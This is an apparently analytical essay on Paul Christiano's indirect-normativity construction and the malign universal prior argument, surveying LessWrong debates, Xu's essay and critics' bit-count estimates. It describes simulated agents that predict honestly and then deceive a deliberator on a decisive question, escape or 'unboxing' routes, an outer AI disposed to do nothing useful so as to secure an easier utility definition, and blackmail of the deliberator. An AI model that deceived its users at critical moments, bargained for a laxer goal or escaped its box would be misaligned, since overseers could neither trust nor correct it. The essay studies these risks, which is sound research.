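An agent inside a computation can affect the deliberator only if the deliberator reads something the agent influences. The agent doesn't need to know that the deliberator exists, but it could choose its output much better if it did. Altair's post suggests that simulated agents could use the questions people put to an oracle to infer what the outside universe is like and how the questioners think. It gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* as a fictional example. In the story, humans receive a simple language lesson from less intelligent beings and realize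 that these beings are simulating them. The humans study the aliens' messages and technology for what they experience as millions of years, then exploit weaknesses in the aliens' systems to build self-replicating machines and escape.

The deliberator's situation would be different in some ways. Imagine that it simulates a planet for ten thousand years and then prints the planet's most respected book on ethics. The inhabitants could influence that book like this:

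1. They come to suspect that they are in a simulation, perhaps because their laws of physics would make an unusually short program.
2. They consider who might run such a program. One possibility is a person with enormous computing power who is unsure what to value and wants advice.
3. They consider what this person would read. Their most respected book on ethics is an obvious candidate, along with a few other things such as their largest monument or their last radio broadcast.
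4. They agree on what they want from the reader, and write all of these with that reader in mind.

The program does exactly what the deliberator told it to do. It simulates the planet correctly and prints the right book.

Each step could fail. The inhabitants might never suspect anything, or might suspect and not care. They might disagree about what to ask for, or guess wrong about what gets printed. There is no evidence about how often a civilization would succeed, and a short story can't provide any. But they would have ten thousand years to think about the deliberator before it had spent a minute thinking about them. They could also get most of their guesses wrong and still succeed, since it takes little effort to write several things with a possible reader in mind.

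The deliberator can accidentally make the guessing easier. If it inserts a message in English asking the inhabitants to compare two theories of justice, it tells them that someone is there, what language that person speaks and what they are confused about. Running the planet without input reveals much less, although the choice of planet and the rule for what to print may still follow a pattern that a clever inhabitant could guess.

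The humans in the story escape by exploiting faults in alien machinery, but Christiano's T is a mathematical definition and has no machinery. An agent inside T can't overheat a chip, corrupt another program's memory or make the screen show anything that the definition doesn't specify. It can only influence the output of the program that contains it. In discussions of keeping dangerous AIs in a box, letting one out is called unboxing. The deliberator could unbox the agent by deciding to run it again with more freedom, or it could be persuaded to write the agent's aims into U. Writing those aims into U would be enough for the agent to affect the physical world, because the outer AI is real and would then serve them.

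### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor could influence the deliberator even if it contained no agent. Someone who reads a prediction about their own behavior may act differently because of it. As Altair points out, a predictor that has to be right must therefore choose among predictions that will still come true after the person reads them, which gives it a kind of control over them.

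Suppose the deliberator runs a program to predict which moral theory it will accept tomorrow. If the program prints "utilitarianism", the deliberator may reason that its future self must have found good arguments for utilitarianism, and accept it. If the program prints "Kantianism", the deliberator may accept that for the same reason. Either prediction would be correct if printed, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the deliberator gets. That will depend on some detail of the program's design or on an agent inside the program. Christiano's function J has a similar problem when several sets of answers are consistent.

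One suggested remedy is to ask what the program would have predicted if nobody had asked. This removes the loop, but Altair notes two difficulties. The prediction may no longer be true, because the person has now read it and may act on it. An extremely accurate predictor might also be unable to handle the supposition that nobody asked, and report only that it would have expected the question. The first difficulty seems minor for a deliberator that only wants to know where its thinking was heading, since that is what the altered question is about.

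### Screening programs before running them

The deliberator might try to inspect each program for agents before running it. Altair's post discusses a related device for avoiding the creation of people, called a nonperson predicate, which examines an algorithm and returns 0 only if the algorithm is definitely not a person. Some programs are easy to classify, such as one that squares the numbers from 1 to 100 and clearly contains no people. A crude safeguard is to reject any program with a part that matches the human genome.

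In general, the task looks extremely hard. Writing a reliable test might require solving most of the problem of making AI safe, in which case the deliberator would no longer need the test. The inspection could also cause what it is meant to prevent. If a test runs parts of the program, or builds a model of a person for comparison, it may create a person. Testing whether a particular agent is friendly could also give it a chance to escape.

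Unlimited computing power doesn't solve this, because even if the deliberator can run a very slow test, it still has to say precisely what the test should look for. One commenter doubted that any sharp line separates people from other systems, and thought that almost every system has at least a tiny amount of sentience. Having aims probably comes in degrees too. A thermostat keeps a room near a target temperature, a chess program plans many moves ahead, and it isn't clear where on this scale a program becomes dangerous to read.

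### The outer AI inside the deliberation

Christiano's deliberator has a strong reason to model one agent in particular, the outer AI, because the deliberator will want to know how that AI would respond to different definitions of U.

The early critic of the construction thought this link was dangerous because it might get the outer AI a definition that was easy to maximize. The critic described the influence as acausal, meaning that no signal passes between the two parties. One party predicts what the other will do and acts on the prediction, so the way the other party decides affects what the first one does. After further thought, the critic called this a pretty strong argument against the whole idea of indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the deliberator was supposed to output.

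Suppose the deliberator is choosing between two definitions of U. The strict one makes U high only if the outer AI does a great deal of good, while the easy one requires only a little. Suppose also that the outer AI is disposed to do nothing useful under the strict definition and a little good under the easy one. A deliberator that foresaw this might choose the easy definition, because a little good is better than none. The outer AI would then get a high U for doing only a little good, and so would benefit from its disposition to do nothing useful under the strict definition.

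The advice to take no input from the outer AI was based on the idea that the AI can't control a program that takes no input from it. The replier called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem", because the program that defines the AI's goal has to keep the AI out, while an ordinary box is meant to keep an AI in. On this view, running a copy of the outer AI during the deliberation is dangerous only for the same reason as running any other unfriendly AI.

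Christiano said that once the deliberator is powerful enough, it lets the outer AI in, or writes a definition that invokes it, because this is how the deliberator controls the AI. The replier was puzzled at first, then distinguished between influencing the final number and influencing the people who decide how it is calculated. The outer AI is supposed to influence only the number, since it earns a high one by behaving well. Another participant thought Christiano expected those people to relax this separation eventually. Once they understood enough theory to do so safely, they might treat it as a rule of thumb for beginners, and simulate part of the outer AI or reason about what it would do under various definitions.

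The distinction does seem to help, because the deliberator's final program outputs only a number. Nobody reads what the program's model of the outer AI produces, so the model has no one to persuade. But whoever decides what the program rewards would, if prudent, want to know beforehand whether the real AI will cooperate. Refusing to run a simulation isn't enough to avoid the problem, because a mathematical proof that the outer AI will do nothing under the strict definition would put the same pressure on the deliberator as watching it do nothing.

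The deliberator has a hypercomputer and the outer AI doesn't, but predicting better can be a disadvantage in a contest of this sort. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who sees that the other has thrown away the steering wheel has to swerve, but might have kept going without seeing it. The deliberator therefore has a reason to decide what it will reward before it looks at the outer AI, and to make that decision irreversible, though it might then commit itself to a bad definition.

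Another commenter suggested viewing the scheme as a trade. The outer AI can act in our world but cares only about a number calculated in another one, where the people deliberating care about our world but can't act in it. The AI turns our world into a utopia, and in exchange the people give it a high number. Earlier discussions of trades between friendly and unfriendly AIs had assumed that human values would get only a small share of a world that an unfriendly AI controlled. The commenter hoped that carefully designing the AI's goal and how it makes decisions could get them nearly all of it. If the scheme is a trade, though, the critic's worry amounts to the AI holding out for better terms, as trading partners normally do.

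### Threats and bargaining

A trading partner can also make threats. In 2013 a LessWrong user announced a new argument against Christiano's approach and said that Christiano had agreed it was serious, but declined to give it because it depended on a topic that people weren't supposed to discuss on the site. The topic was related to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong reference page, Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the thought experiment for several years under a general policy on potentially harmful information.

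The replies are about blackmail, so the worry is that an agent the deliberator simulates or reasons about could threaten to do something terrible unless the deliberator gives it what it wants. Limits on deception wouldn't prevent this, because someone can give in to a threat while fully understanding what is happening.

One commenter, who worked on decision theory, said that the problem wasn't specific to Christiano's approach. A distant attacker could use blackmail to take over any AI whose designers hadn't prepared it for this. AIs that take into account how others predict them would be vulnerable, however their goals were defined. So would AIs that consider only the ordinary causal effects of their actions, if they met agents who could credibly commit to carrying out threats. The solution required a situation in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer, and nobody yet knew how to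 describe one precisely. Someone else thought that a successful argument of this kind would doom every indirect approach to defining an AI's goals but might not affect direct ones. The first view seems closer to right, since an AI with directly programmed goals can also meet agents that make threats. However, a deliberator that explores huge numbers of possible minds will meet far more such agents.

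A defender of indirect normativity doubted that blackmail is a separate problem, because it is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. In the defender's view, the word mostly expresses how it feels when a much better bargainer treats you very unfairly. The remedy would be to learn to bargain well, and to avoid bargaining with strong opponents until then. Another participant asked whether we would want an AI to blackmail Alice for a dollar if that saved Bob from some suffering. Many people would at least hesitate, which suggests that "never blackmail anyone" is not obviously part of what we value.

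The defender added that the people in the deliberation can avoid bargaining before they are ready, whether that would mean bargaining with merely human ability or with tools they don't understand well. This is sensible because a threat is only worth making if the other side might give in. Suppose a simulated agent gains 10 units of whatever it wants if the deliberator yields, and loses 1 unit by carrying out the threat if the deliberator refuses. If the chance of yielding is p, the agent expects to gain 10p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is more than 1/11. So a deliberator that would refuse nine times out of ten is still worth threatening. If the agent loses nothing by carrying out the threat, any chance of success is enough. A policy of refusing deters threats only if the deliberator follows it very reliably and the agent can tell.

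The reference page on Roko's basilisk gives some reasons not to take such threats very seriously. Once an agent exists, punishing people for past decisions doesn't further its plans, so by default it will see this as a waste of resources. Some decision theories do let an agent carry out such threats and promises, for the same reasons that they let two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But an agent that can make these threats is not necessarily vulnerable to them. Blackmail would also require a lot of shared information and trust, which doesn't seem to exist between people today and an AI that nobody has built.

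This is less reassuring in the deliberator's case. People today can't examine a future AI in detail, but a deliberator with a hypercomputer can run an agent from beginning to end and see exactly what it would do after a refusal. The deliberator would then supply the information that makes the agent's threat credible. Promises also depend on how closely the deliberator looks. If it frees an agent in return for a promise and is only guessing whether the agent will keep it, the agent has little reason to do so, because breaking the promise wouldn't have changed the guess. Examining agents closely enough to make honest deals possible therefore also makes the deliberator easier to threaten.

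Refusing to bargain also requires recognizing the situation in time. One person thought of the withheld argument when he first read Christiano's construction, but didn't mention it because he assumed Christiano already knew. Another kept quiet because of the ban. Similarly, several people in the deliberation could notice a danger without any of them warning the others.

The defender thought the outer AI was more likely to lose. If its designers gave it a poor decision theory, other agents could outbargain it until it effectively stopped working out what the deliberator wants. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* argues that people can leave it to AI to understand decision theory, just as they might delegate questions about what is good. But the outer AI has to make decisions before it has worked out the deliberator's conclusions, and somebody could threaten it during that time. The defender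 saw this as a reason to understand bargaining and blackmail before building such an AI.

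## Why might a universal prior give answers chosen by someone else?

A deliberator that never simulates a planet on purpose would still want to make predictions, perhaps about how the outer AI will behave under some definition of U, or what a group of wise people would conclude after a thousand years of discussion. With a hypercomputer, it would be tempted to use Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s and that is in some ways the best possible. But the method combines the predictions of every program that fits the data, and some of those programs may contain agents.

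### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction represents data as a string of 0s and 1s, and treats every program that could have printed the string as a hypothesis about where it came from. Shorter programs count for more. A program p that is |p| bits long has weight 2^−|p|, so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior M gives a string x the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with x:

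M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over every program p whose output begins with x

No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from going above 1. To predict the bit that comes after 0101, the deliberator compares M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 15 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only 1s. The first has 2^5, or 32, times the weight of the second, so the prior gives a 97% chance that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1, the first program no longer fits the data.

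No ordinary computer can calculate M exactly, because it can't always determine whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print more. A hypercomputer with a halting oracle could calculate M to as many decimal places as the deliberator wants. Christiano's T, which has unlimited memory but no oracle, could get ever closer to M by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine how close it was.

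The method has a guaranteed limit on its expected total error. The error on each prediction is the difference between the prior's probability of a 1 and the true probability. If the shortest program that gives the true probabilities for the data is K bits long, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, however many predictions are made. For a 250-bit program, that limit is about 87, so over a billion predictions the expected average squared error would be less than one in ten million.

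The reason something like this holds is easiest to see when the data contain no randomness. The true program starts with at least 2^−250 of the total weight. Whenever the prior gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight is on programs that this bit rules out, so the true program's share at least doubles. A share can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 250 times, however long the sequence is.

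### What the error bound leaves open

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. Suppose the deliberator asks a billion unimportant yes-or-no questions and one decisive one. A single confident mistake adds only about 1 to the total, so the prior could answer every unimportant question perfectly, get the decisive one wrong, and still satisfy the bound.

Mistakes wouldn't matter much if they occurred at random. With 87 mistakes among a billion questions, the chance of getting the decisive question wrong would be less than one in ten million. But an agent that could recognize the decisive question could answer only that one incorrectly.

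The guarantee also depends on the deliberator finding out the right answers. Programs that predict tomorrow's weather wrongly are ruled out tomorrow, but programs that give the deliberator a wrong theory of ethics aren't, because nobody will ever show it the correct one. Christiano has said that agents inside the prior could choose to deviate only on important decisions where the user can't get feedback. He agreed that the problem wouldn't be important if the user could get feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

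### From short programs to agents with a motive

In 2016 Christiano argued that the prior does contain agents like this, and that they probably make up its largest part whenever someone uses it for a meaningful decision. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument and adds examples. A malign hypothesis is a program in the prior whose inhabitants choose its predictions in order to influence whoever is using the prior. The argument that such hypotheses matter has four premises:

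1. Some very short programs contain whole universes.
2. Agents appear in some of these universes and gradually come to control much of what happens there.
3. Some of these agents want to influence people in other universes who use the universal prior.
4. They predict those people's data correctly until they can gain something by predicting it wrongly.

A standard example of a tiny universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and that 2 bytes could specify which cell to read and how often. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, although the suggested range is 10 to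 1,000 bytes.

The lengths of the Life programs are real, but the 8 bytes for intelligent life are close to pure speculation. The supporting examples are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself, both of which are far from a civilization. The 6-byte count for the rules also leaves out the powerful operations built into the language. Christiano went further and expected that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could probably contain universes hospitable to life.

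The second premise is more plausible if the first is true. Evolution is a simple process that could happen in many kinds of universe, and the prior doesn't penalize programs for taking a long time. An instruction to run for 10^100 steps is shorter than an instruction to run for an arbitrary fifty-digit number of steps. So the agents can have as long as they need to evolve, spread and work out their own laws of physics.

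Agents who know that their physics is simple can infer that their universe has a fair amount of weight in the prior. They can then affect the prior's predictions by what they do in the place where the program simulating their universe reads its output. Xu illustrates this with a program that simulates our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100 onward, prints 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could choose what it prints by moving iron. This program is too complicated to have much weight, but agents with a complete theory of their physics could look for simpler places. In the Game of Life, for example, they might try to control cells that were on at the beginning. They could use many such places at once, and these might take up only a tiny part of their universe.

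They would have a motive if someone elsewhere used the prior to decide something important. In the most extreme case, the user asks which program to write and run next, and the agents get the user to write a program that contains them. Most civilizations might have no interest in this, but that makes less difference than one might expect. If only one in a thousand tries, the weight of the attempt falls by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to the program. (A separate objection, which *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* raises, is that the prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does.)

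To gain influence, the agents first have to predict well, since a program that gets the data wrong is ruled out. So they would simulate many other universes, look for people who use the prior, work out what those people's instruments will record, and reproduce it in their own output. Christiano thought that some agents would predict accurately forever, but that most would eventually distort their predictions to get something they want.

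A program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then starts lying doesn't need an extra instruction that says when to start, so the switch doesn't make a malign hypothesis longer than an honest one. The program contains only the laws of a universe, its starting state and a rule for reading the output. The agents in that universe decide when to lie, and their decision follows from the laws and the starting state.

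### Why the roundabout program could be shorter

Xu uses an imaginary programming language to make it seem less odd that the shortest way to describe some data would go through a civilization in another universe. The language works like Python, except that you have to type every character outside quotation marks ten times. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any long program in the new language is to type exec once, repeating each letter ten times, and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all of the shortest programs would bypass them.

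Suppose the deliberator wants to predict what a particular person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or our entire universe from the beginning. Simulating the universe takes by far the most computation, but that program may be the shortest, because the universe's starting state was probably much simpler than the Earth's. The program then has to pick out one person's typing from everything that ever happens, which could take a lot of bits. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and prints whatever they choose to send.

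Some invented numbers show what the comparison depends on. Suppose the intended hypothesis, which describes how the data really arise, needs 150 bits for our laws of physics and 100 bits to locate the data. The malign hypothesis needs 120 bits for a simpler universe, 10 for a rule that reads its output, and 30 because ours is only one of the agents' many possible targets. The last column also adds the bits needed to locate the data to the malign hypothesis.

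| Invented cost in bits | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis | Malign hypothesis that must also locate the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Output channel | included in location | 10 | 10 |
| Choice of target | none | 30 | 30 |
| Location of the data | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 160 | 260 |
| Weight compared with the intended hypothesis | 1 | 2^90 | about 1/1,000 |

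In the middle case, the malign hypothesis has 2^90 (about 10^27) times more weight than the intended one, so the agents control the deliberator's prediction. More data wouldn't change this ratio while the agents were predicting correctly, because both hypotheses would fit the data equally well. If the agents lied about something the deliberator could check, the malign hypothesis would be ruled out and the deliberator would rely on the intended one, but this would happen too late if the lie was about what to output as U.

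In the last column, the malign hypothesis has only a thousandth of the weight, so the agents could shift a prediction by about a tenth of a percentage point, which would be fairly harmless in most cases. The argument therefore depends on whether the agents avoid the 100 bits.

The agents might need fewer bits to locate the data because of how they search for it. A program could read a string from an enormous number of places in a universe, and singling out one place among 2^100 takes 100 bits. The agents care only about the few places where somebody is using the prior to make an important decision, and they can find these by studying simulations instead of having a location written into their program. If there are about a billion such places, dividing their efforts among them uses 30 bits. Christiano gave the example of a camera that a robot uses to make decisions, which is no simpler to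 locate than any other spot on Earth but is more important. If only one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, agents who ignore the rest save about 50 bits.

However, the 30 bits have to be enough to specify any universe the agents might want to influence. Programs of 150 bits could describe up to 2^150 different sets of laws, and 30 bits can distinguish only about a billion targets, so the estimate assumes that very few of these laws lead to anyone who uses this prior for an important decision. Even if that assumption is far off, the malign hypothesis would still have more weight than the intended one with up to 2^119 equally attractive targets, if the other numbers are unchanged.

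The agents can also save bits by considering which version of the prior people use. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a universe that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. This difference is limited, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with an added interpreter, but it can still be large. Agents gain little by trying to influence someone whose version of the prior gives their universe almost no weight, so they can concentrate on people whose version favors it. This is sometimes called the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a favorable version, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to try to influence. Ignoring everything else would multiply the agents' weight on the remaining targets by a billion to a trillion, equivalent to saving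 30 to 40 bits.

Xu also argues that the agents have a wide margin, because the deliberator's data would contain at least a megabyte of information about who is using the prior and why, while a universe with agents might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. Comparing these figures directly would be misleading, since a short program can produce a very long output. The intended hypothesis in the table is only 250 bits long but could print many megabytes of data. The stronger point is that the argument needs only one universe that is simple enough and has inhabitants who want to influence the deliberator, even if most universes with agents don't meet these conditions.

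### Who pays for the output channel?

A critic writing in 2018 doubted that the agents' output channel could be specified in few bits. The simplest rules for reading a universe start at the beginning of time, long before any agents exist. In the Game of Life, a rule that prints the state of some cell at every step would have printed a great deal before anyone evolved who could control the cell. A rule that reads from a place and time the agents can control would be less natural, and so would take more bits.

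Christiano answered that this applies equally to the intended hypothesis. A program that simulates our universe and prints what a camera records must also skip most of history and start reading at one peculiar place. The outcome depends on which channel is simpler, and he found it hard to see how the camera could be the simpler one.

The critic accepted that both hypotheses have awkward channels, but pointed out that this isn't enough for the argument. Specifying the channel accounts for nearly all the complexity of the intended hypothesis, so the agents have no significant advantage if their channel is just as complicated. This is essentially the difference between the last two columns of the table.

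Christiano gave reasons to expect a difference. The agents can look for the channel that is easiest to specify, whereas people who install a camera don't care how easily someone could specify it in terms of fundamental physics. The agents can also concentrate on important decisions without their program having to define "important", and they benefit from the anthropic update. The critic eventually agreed with him. These reasons seem right, but they show only that the agents' channel probably takes fewer bits to specify. They don't show that the whole program is shorter, since it also has to contain a universe where agents evolve and decide to do all this.

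Another participant in these discussions took the argument's main premise to be that, for some strings, a program containing a reasoner who decides to predict the string is shorter than the program that naturally generates it. The reasoner's program would then account for most of the string's probability. The participant found it very plausible that some strings are like this, but doubted that most are. Even when agents have influence, they may not change the deliberator's answer, because they could raise the probability of a false continuation far above what it should be without making it more likely than the true one. The table's last column shows such a case.

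A reader of the clarification worried that specifying when the program should start reading might take a huge number of bits, because agents need an immense time to evolve and think. The reader then suggested that the program could instead watch one place and start reading when it finds a short trigger sequence that is unlikely to occur naturally. The agents could think for as long as they liked and then produce the trigger. Someone else noted that the intended hypothesis also needs a starting time.

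Another objection was that a program that deceives the deliberator about a string must contain all the information needed to specify that string, plus whatever it takes to specify an agent, so it should always be longer than the intended program. Christiano replied that the intended program already has to specify a universe that can support life, so the two programs share most of the bits needed to produce agents. The agents then pick at random from the strings they want to influence, which takes fewer bits than specifying one of them from scratch. The objector answered that if a string is worth predicting, there should be some simple reason why, and that reason should give a short way to specify the string without any agents.

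### Can the agents know what their universe prints?

Some years later another critic argued that the agents couldn't use a channel at all. A Turing machine in the prior has work tapes, which hold the simulated universe, and an output tape. The machine writes to the output tape but never reads from it, so nothing on that tape affects the universe. The universe's inhabitants can discover their laws of physics, but they can't learn from any experiment which events the machine prints. They can't even tell whether turning a cell on would print a 1 or a 0, because for each machine that does one there is an equally simple machine that does the other.

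The critic gave an example with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants would have no evidence about which of these each instruction did, leaving 3^80 possibilities, or roughly 2^127. If agents had to guess one, the guess would take 127 bits instead of the 10 in the table. The malign hypothesis would then need 277 bits in total, and the intended hypothesis would easily outweigh it.

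Christiano agreed that the agents would never learn whether their efforts worked. He imagined a civilization that tries many channels, for instance by running extremely high-energy experiments, controlling a physical field at one special spot, or building huge structures that a simple rule would detect. Nearly all of these attempts would fail. But only a tiny fraction of output rules happen to print what a particular camera records, and he was confident that a civilization deliberately trying to match output rules would match a much larger fraction. So the 127 bits can't count against the agents alone, since the intended hypothesis also needs an output rule that happens to be right.

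The critic's other main point was that a harmless program could compete with the agents. The anthropic update is simple enough to write directly into a program, which would search possible universes for data that matter to important decisions and print them, with no agents who might later lie. It would save as many bits as the agents do by ignoring unimportant places. In the table's terms, it would also need 30 bits to choose a target, so it would outweigh the malign hypothesis if it could describe "data that somebody is using for an important decision" in fewer than 130 bits. This is a more precise version of the earlier suggestion that anything worth predicting should have a short description.

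The critic eventually put numbers on each step. The first column gives best guesses, and the second gives the range in which the critic thought the guess would probably end up after another hour of thought:

| Step | Best guess in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents appear | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't printed anything yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
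| They decide to imitate data from important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive the user later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the malign hypothesis | 96 | |
| Harmless program that does the same search directly | 30 | 18–100 |

On these guesses, the harmless program has 2^66 times the weight of the malign one. Christiano disputed several of the guesses. The fourth and fifth steps together take 20 bits, which means only about one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior. He found that fraction surprisingly low, though not totally indefensible. He also thought that a single step that takes fewer bits could replace the first three. A program could search many universes for some recognizable pattern that agents can build, like a beacon, and print what the pattern encodes. He thought it extremely likely that some such pattern would be easier to specify than an important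 decision.

The critic agreed that this would save a significant number of bits, and lowered the guess for the third step from 40 to 25 bits. But the program would still need a rule for turning a beacon into a string of bits and for choosing between beacons that disagree. The critic's first impression was that searching for beacons and for important data would differ by only about 8 to 15 bits.

I think neither side can show that its numbers are right. Christiano himself said that all the action is in the additive constants, meaning the fixed number of bits that each part of a program needs. Nobody has written any of these programs, and an uncertainty of 10 bits changes the ratio by a factor of a thousand. The range for the third step alone covers 132 bits, which is more than the whole difference between the two hypotheses in the invented example. The argument does establish that a predictor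 can satisfy Solomonoff's error bound and still be controlled by agents. Whether the actual prior is like that depends on lengths that no one knows how to estimate well. (There is also the question of whether a prior that expects interference from such agents is simply right to expect it, which *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes as the intuition behind earlier skepticism.)

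### Why the deliberator would be an attractive target

Agents who want influence would focus most on the users with the most at stake, and few users could have more at stake than the deliberator, because its conclusions define U and a powerful AI will act on U. Xu mentions a similar case from Christiano, in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct a goal that will control the entire future. Agents in the prior would presumably care about that decision, and the goal would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. If the agents trade with one another across universes, the goal might still include some fraction of human values.

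The deliberator could also be compromised before it asks anything. In Christiano's 2012 construction, H is the simplest system that matches data about a real person's brain. Because this search keeps only the shortest program, a malign hypothesis would become H if it were a single bit shorter than the honest model of the person; it wouldn't need an advantage of 2^90. It could behave exactly like that person throughout the recorded data and start choosing its own answers when the deliberation began.

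## Does the malign-prior argument survive its objections?

The argument could fail even if the malign hypotheses are short. Agents inside a program might not be able to learn enough about the prior to influence anyone who uses it, or the deliberator might be able to remove their reason for trying. Or a prior that predicts interference from simulators might be correct.

### Can agents influence a prior they can't compute?

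Every hypothesis in the universal prior is an ordinary program, so the agents inside it can only do ordinary computation, but the prior itself is uncomputable. In 2024 a critic pointed out that this makes it hard to see how the agents could search other universes for people who use the prior. They can't simulate a universe containing a machine that can calculate the prior, so anyone they find in a universe they can simulate must be using a computable substitute.

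Agents would also have trouble manipulating the substitute. To resemble the prior, it has to run a great many programs, including the one that contains the agents. Agents who simulate someone using it are therefore simulating themselves too, along with much of the universe that is irrelevant to them, and the copy runs far more slowly than they do. They finish their output long before the simulated user reads it, and can't change it afterward. People would also want quick answers, so they would probably choose a substitute that gives little weight to slow programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to print a few bits is extremely slow. The critic concluded that agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it, and have no influence over a faster substitute that they could reason about.

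More generally, the critic doubted that one item in a search can steer the whole search. If an item understands the search well enough to do that, the search seems unnecessary, because you could just ask that item. The malign-prior argument needs a gap between the power required to use the prior and the power required to understand the prior well enough to influence it. The critic allowed that such a gap might exist, but wanted someone to show that it does.

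A defender answered with an analogy. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and can exploit this without creating copies of the government and all ten experts. Another participant objected that the other nine can do the same, so the expert has to predict them too. The defender thought this made it an ordinary game, which the best player will tend to win. Someone else imagined several skilled geometers who each know different facts about a pyramid. You can work out which of them can calculate its volume without knowing anything about how their minds work.

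The two sides also disagreed about whether it is safe to treat the agents as if they could calculate the prior exactly. The defender noted that chess programs don't need a perfect model of their opponent's model of them, and play quite well even if they treat distant moves as random. The critic thought small errors might matter much more here, just as engineers get the forces on a wing badly wrong if they ignore the thin layer of air at its surface, which behaves differently from the rest. If agents simulate a user with an approximate prior, which contains agents with an even cruder one, and so on, nobody knows whether the errors stay small.

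These analogies show that a gap is possible, but not that it would favor agents in a simple universe. How much these agents need to understand also depends on what kind of computer the deliberator has.

### A hypercomputer and ordinary programs

Suppose the deliberator has a halting oracle and uses it to calculate the true prior. The agents can't simulate the oracle, but they may not need to. They can simulate the deliberator up to the moment it first queries the oracle for a prediction. By then they know what data the deliberator will supply, so they can reproduce those data in their own output and add whatever continuation they want the deliberator to see.

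They can also keep track of what happens after the oracle answers. If their program has most of the weight, the oracle will give the answer they chose, so they can put it into their simulation and continue to the next question. If they don't control the answers, they can simulate what happens after each possible answer, with a penalty of one bit for every yes-or-no answer they have to guess. After forty such answers, the penalty would be 40 bits. But the intended hypothesis has the same penalty, because it is also an ordinary program that can't calculate what the oracle says.

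The deliberator also loses some of the error bound's protection. The bound assumes that some program gives the true probabilities for the data, and there may be no such program if the data depend on an uncomputable predictor's output. For example, someone could use one copy of the predictor to find out what another copy will predict and then do the opposite, so the predictor would be wrong every time. A reviewer of Xu's essay concluded from this that the prior isn't malign in itself. If the data come from a computable world that the predictions don't affect, agents who keep lying lose their influence as data accumulate. They have more room to manipulate when people act on the predictions, as the deliberator would.

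So uncomputability doesn't protect the deliberator much. It makes it harder for agents to judge how much weight their program has compared with all the others, but they can try anyway, and they lose little if they fail.

### An approximation with a time limit

Christiano's T has unlimited memory but no oracle, so the deliberator would have to approximate the prior. It might run every program of up to 1,000 bits for 10^1000 steps each. The agents would probably have enough time to evolve, simulate the deliberation up to the query and write their message. They couldn't simulate the query itself, because it runs a huge number of programs, including their own, for 10^1000 steps. But as in the oracle case, they mostly need to know what happens before the query.

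By contrast, if a physical computer stops each program after a few trillion steps, no program that has to simulate billions of years of evolution will print anything, so the agents contribute nothing. The critic's objection is strongest here, especially if the approximation also favors fast programs. The main reason is now that the agents take too long to simulate, rather than that the prior is uncomputable.

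A time limit doesn't exclude every agent, though. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one person proposed limiting both program length and running time in Solomonoff induction, which keeps a version of the error bound relative to programs within those limits. Another pointed out that our own universe takes far too much computation to fit, so the surviving programs wouldn't be scientific theories in the usual sense. The search might instead find a compact, efficient reasoner that predicts well and has its own aims. The proposer doubted this, because a general reasoner that works out how to make a prediction will hardly ever be shorter than a program that just makes it. The reply was that a description of even a moderately complex world can easily be longer than a description of a reasoner that learns about it.

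### Programs that can consult the same oracle

The uncomputability objection disappears if the agents have the same oracle as the deliberator. An ordinary halting oracle can't be shared like this because, although it can predict machines that have no oracle, it can't in general predict machines that use it. If it could, a machine could query the oracle about its own next action and then do something else.

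*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this paradox by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. The deliberator, or any other machine, can query the oracle about whether a machine M, which may itself consult the oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, but it may answer randomly if the two are equal.

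Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making 1 − q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be one half. The machine's output is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the oracle's answers are consistent.

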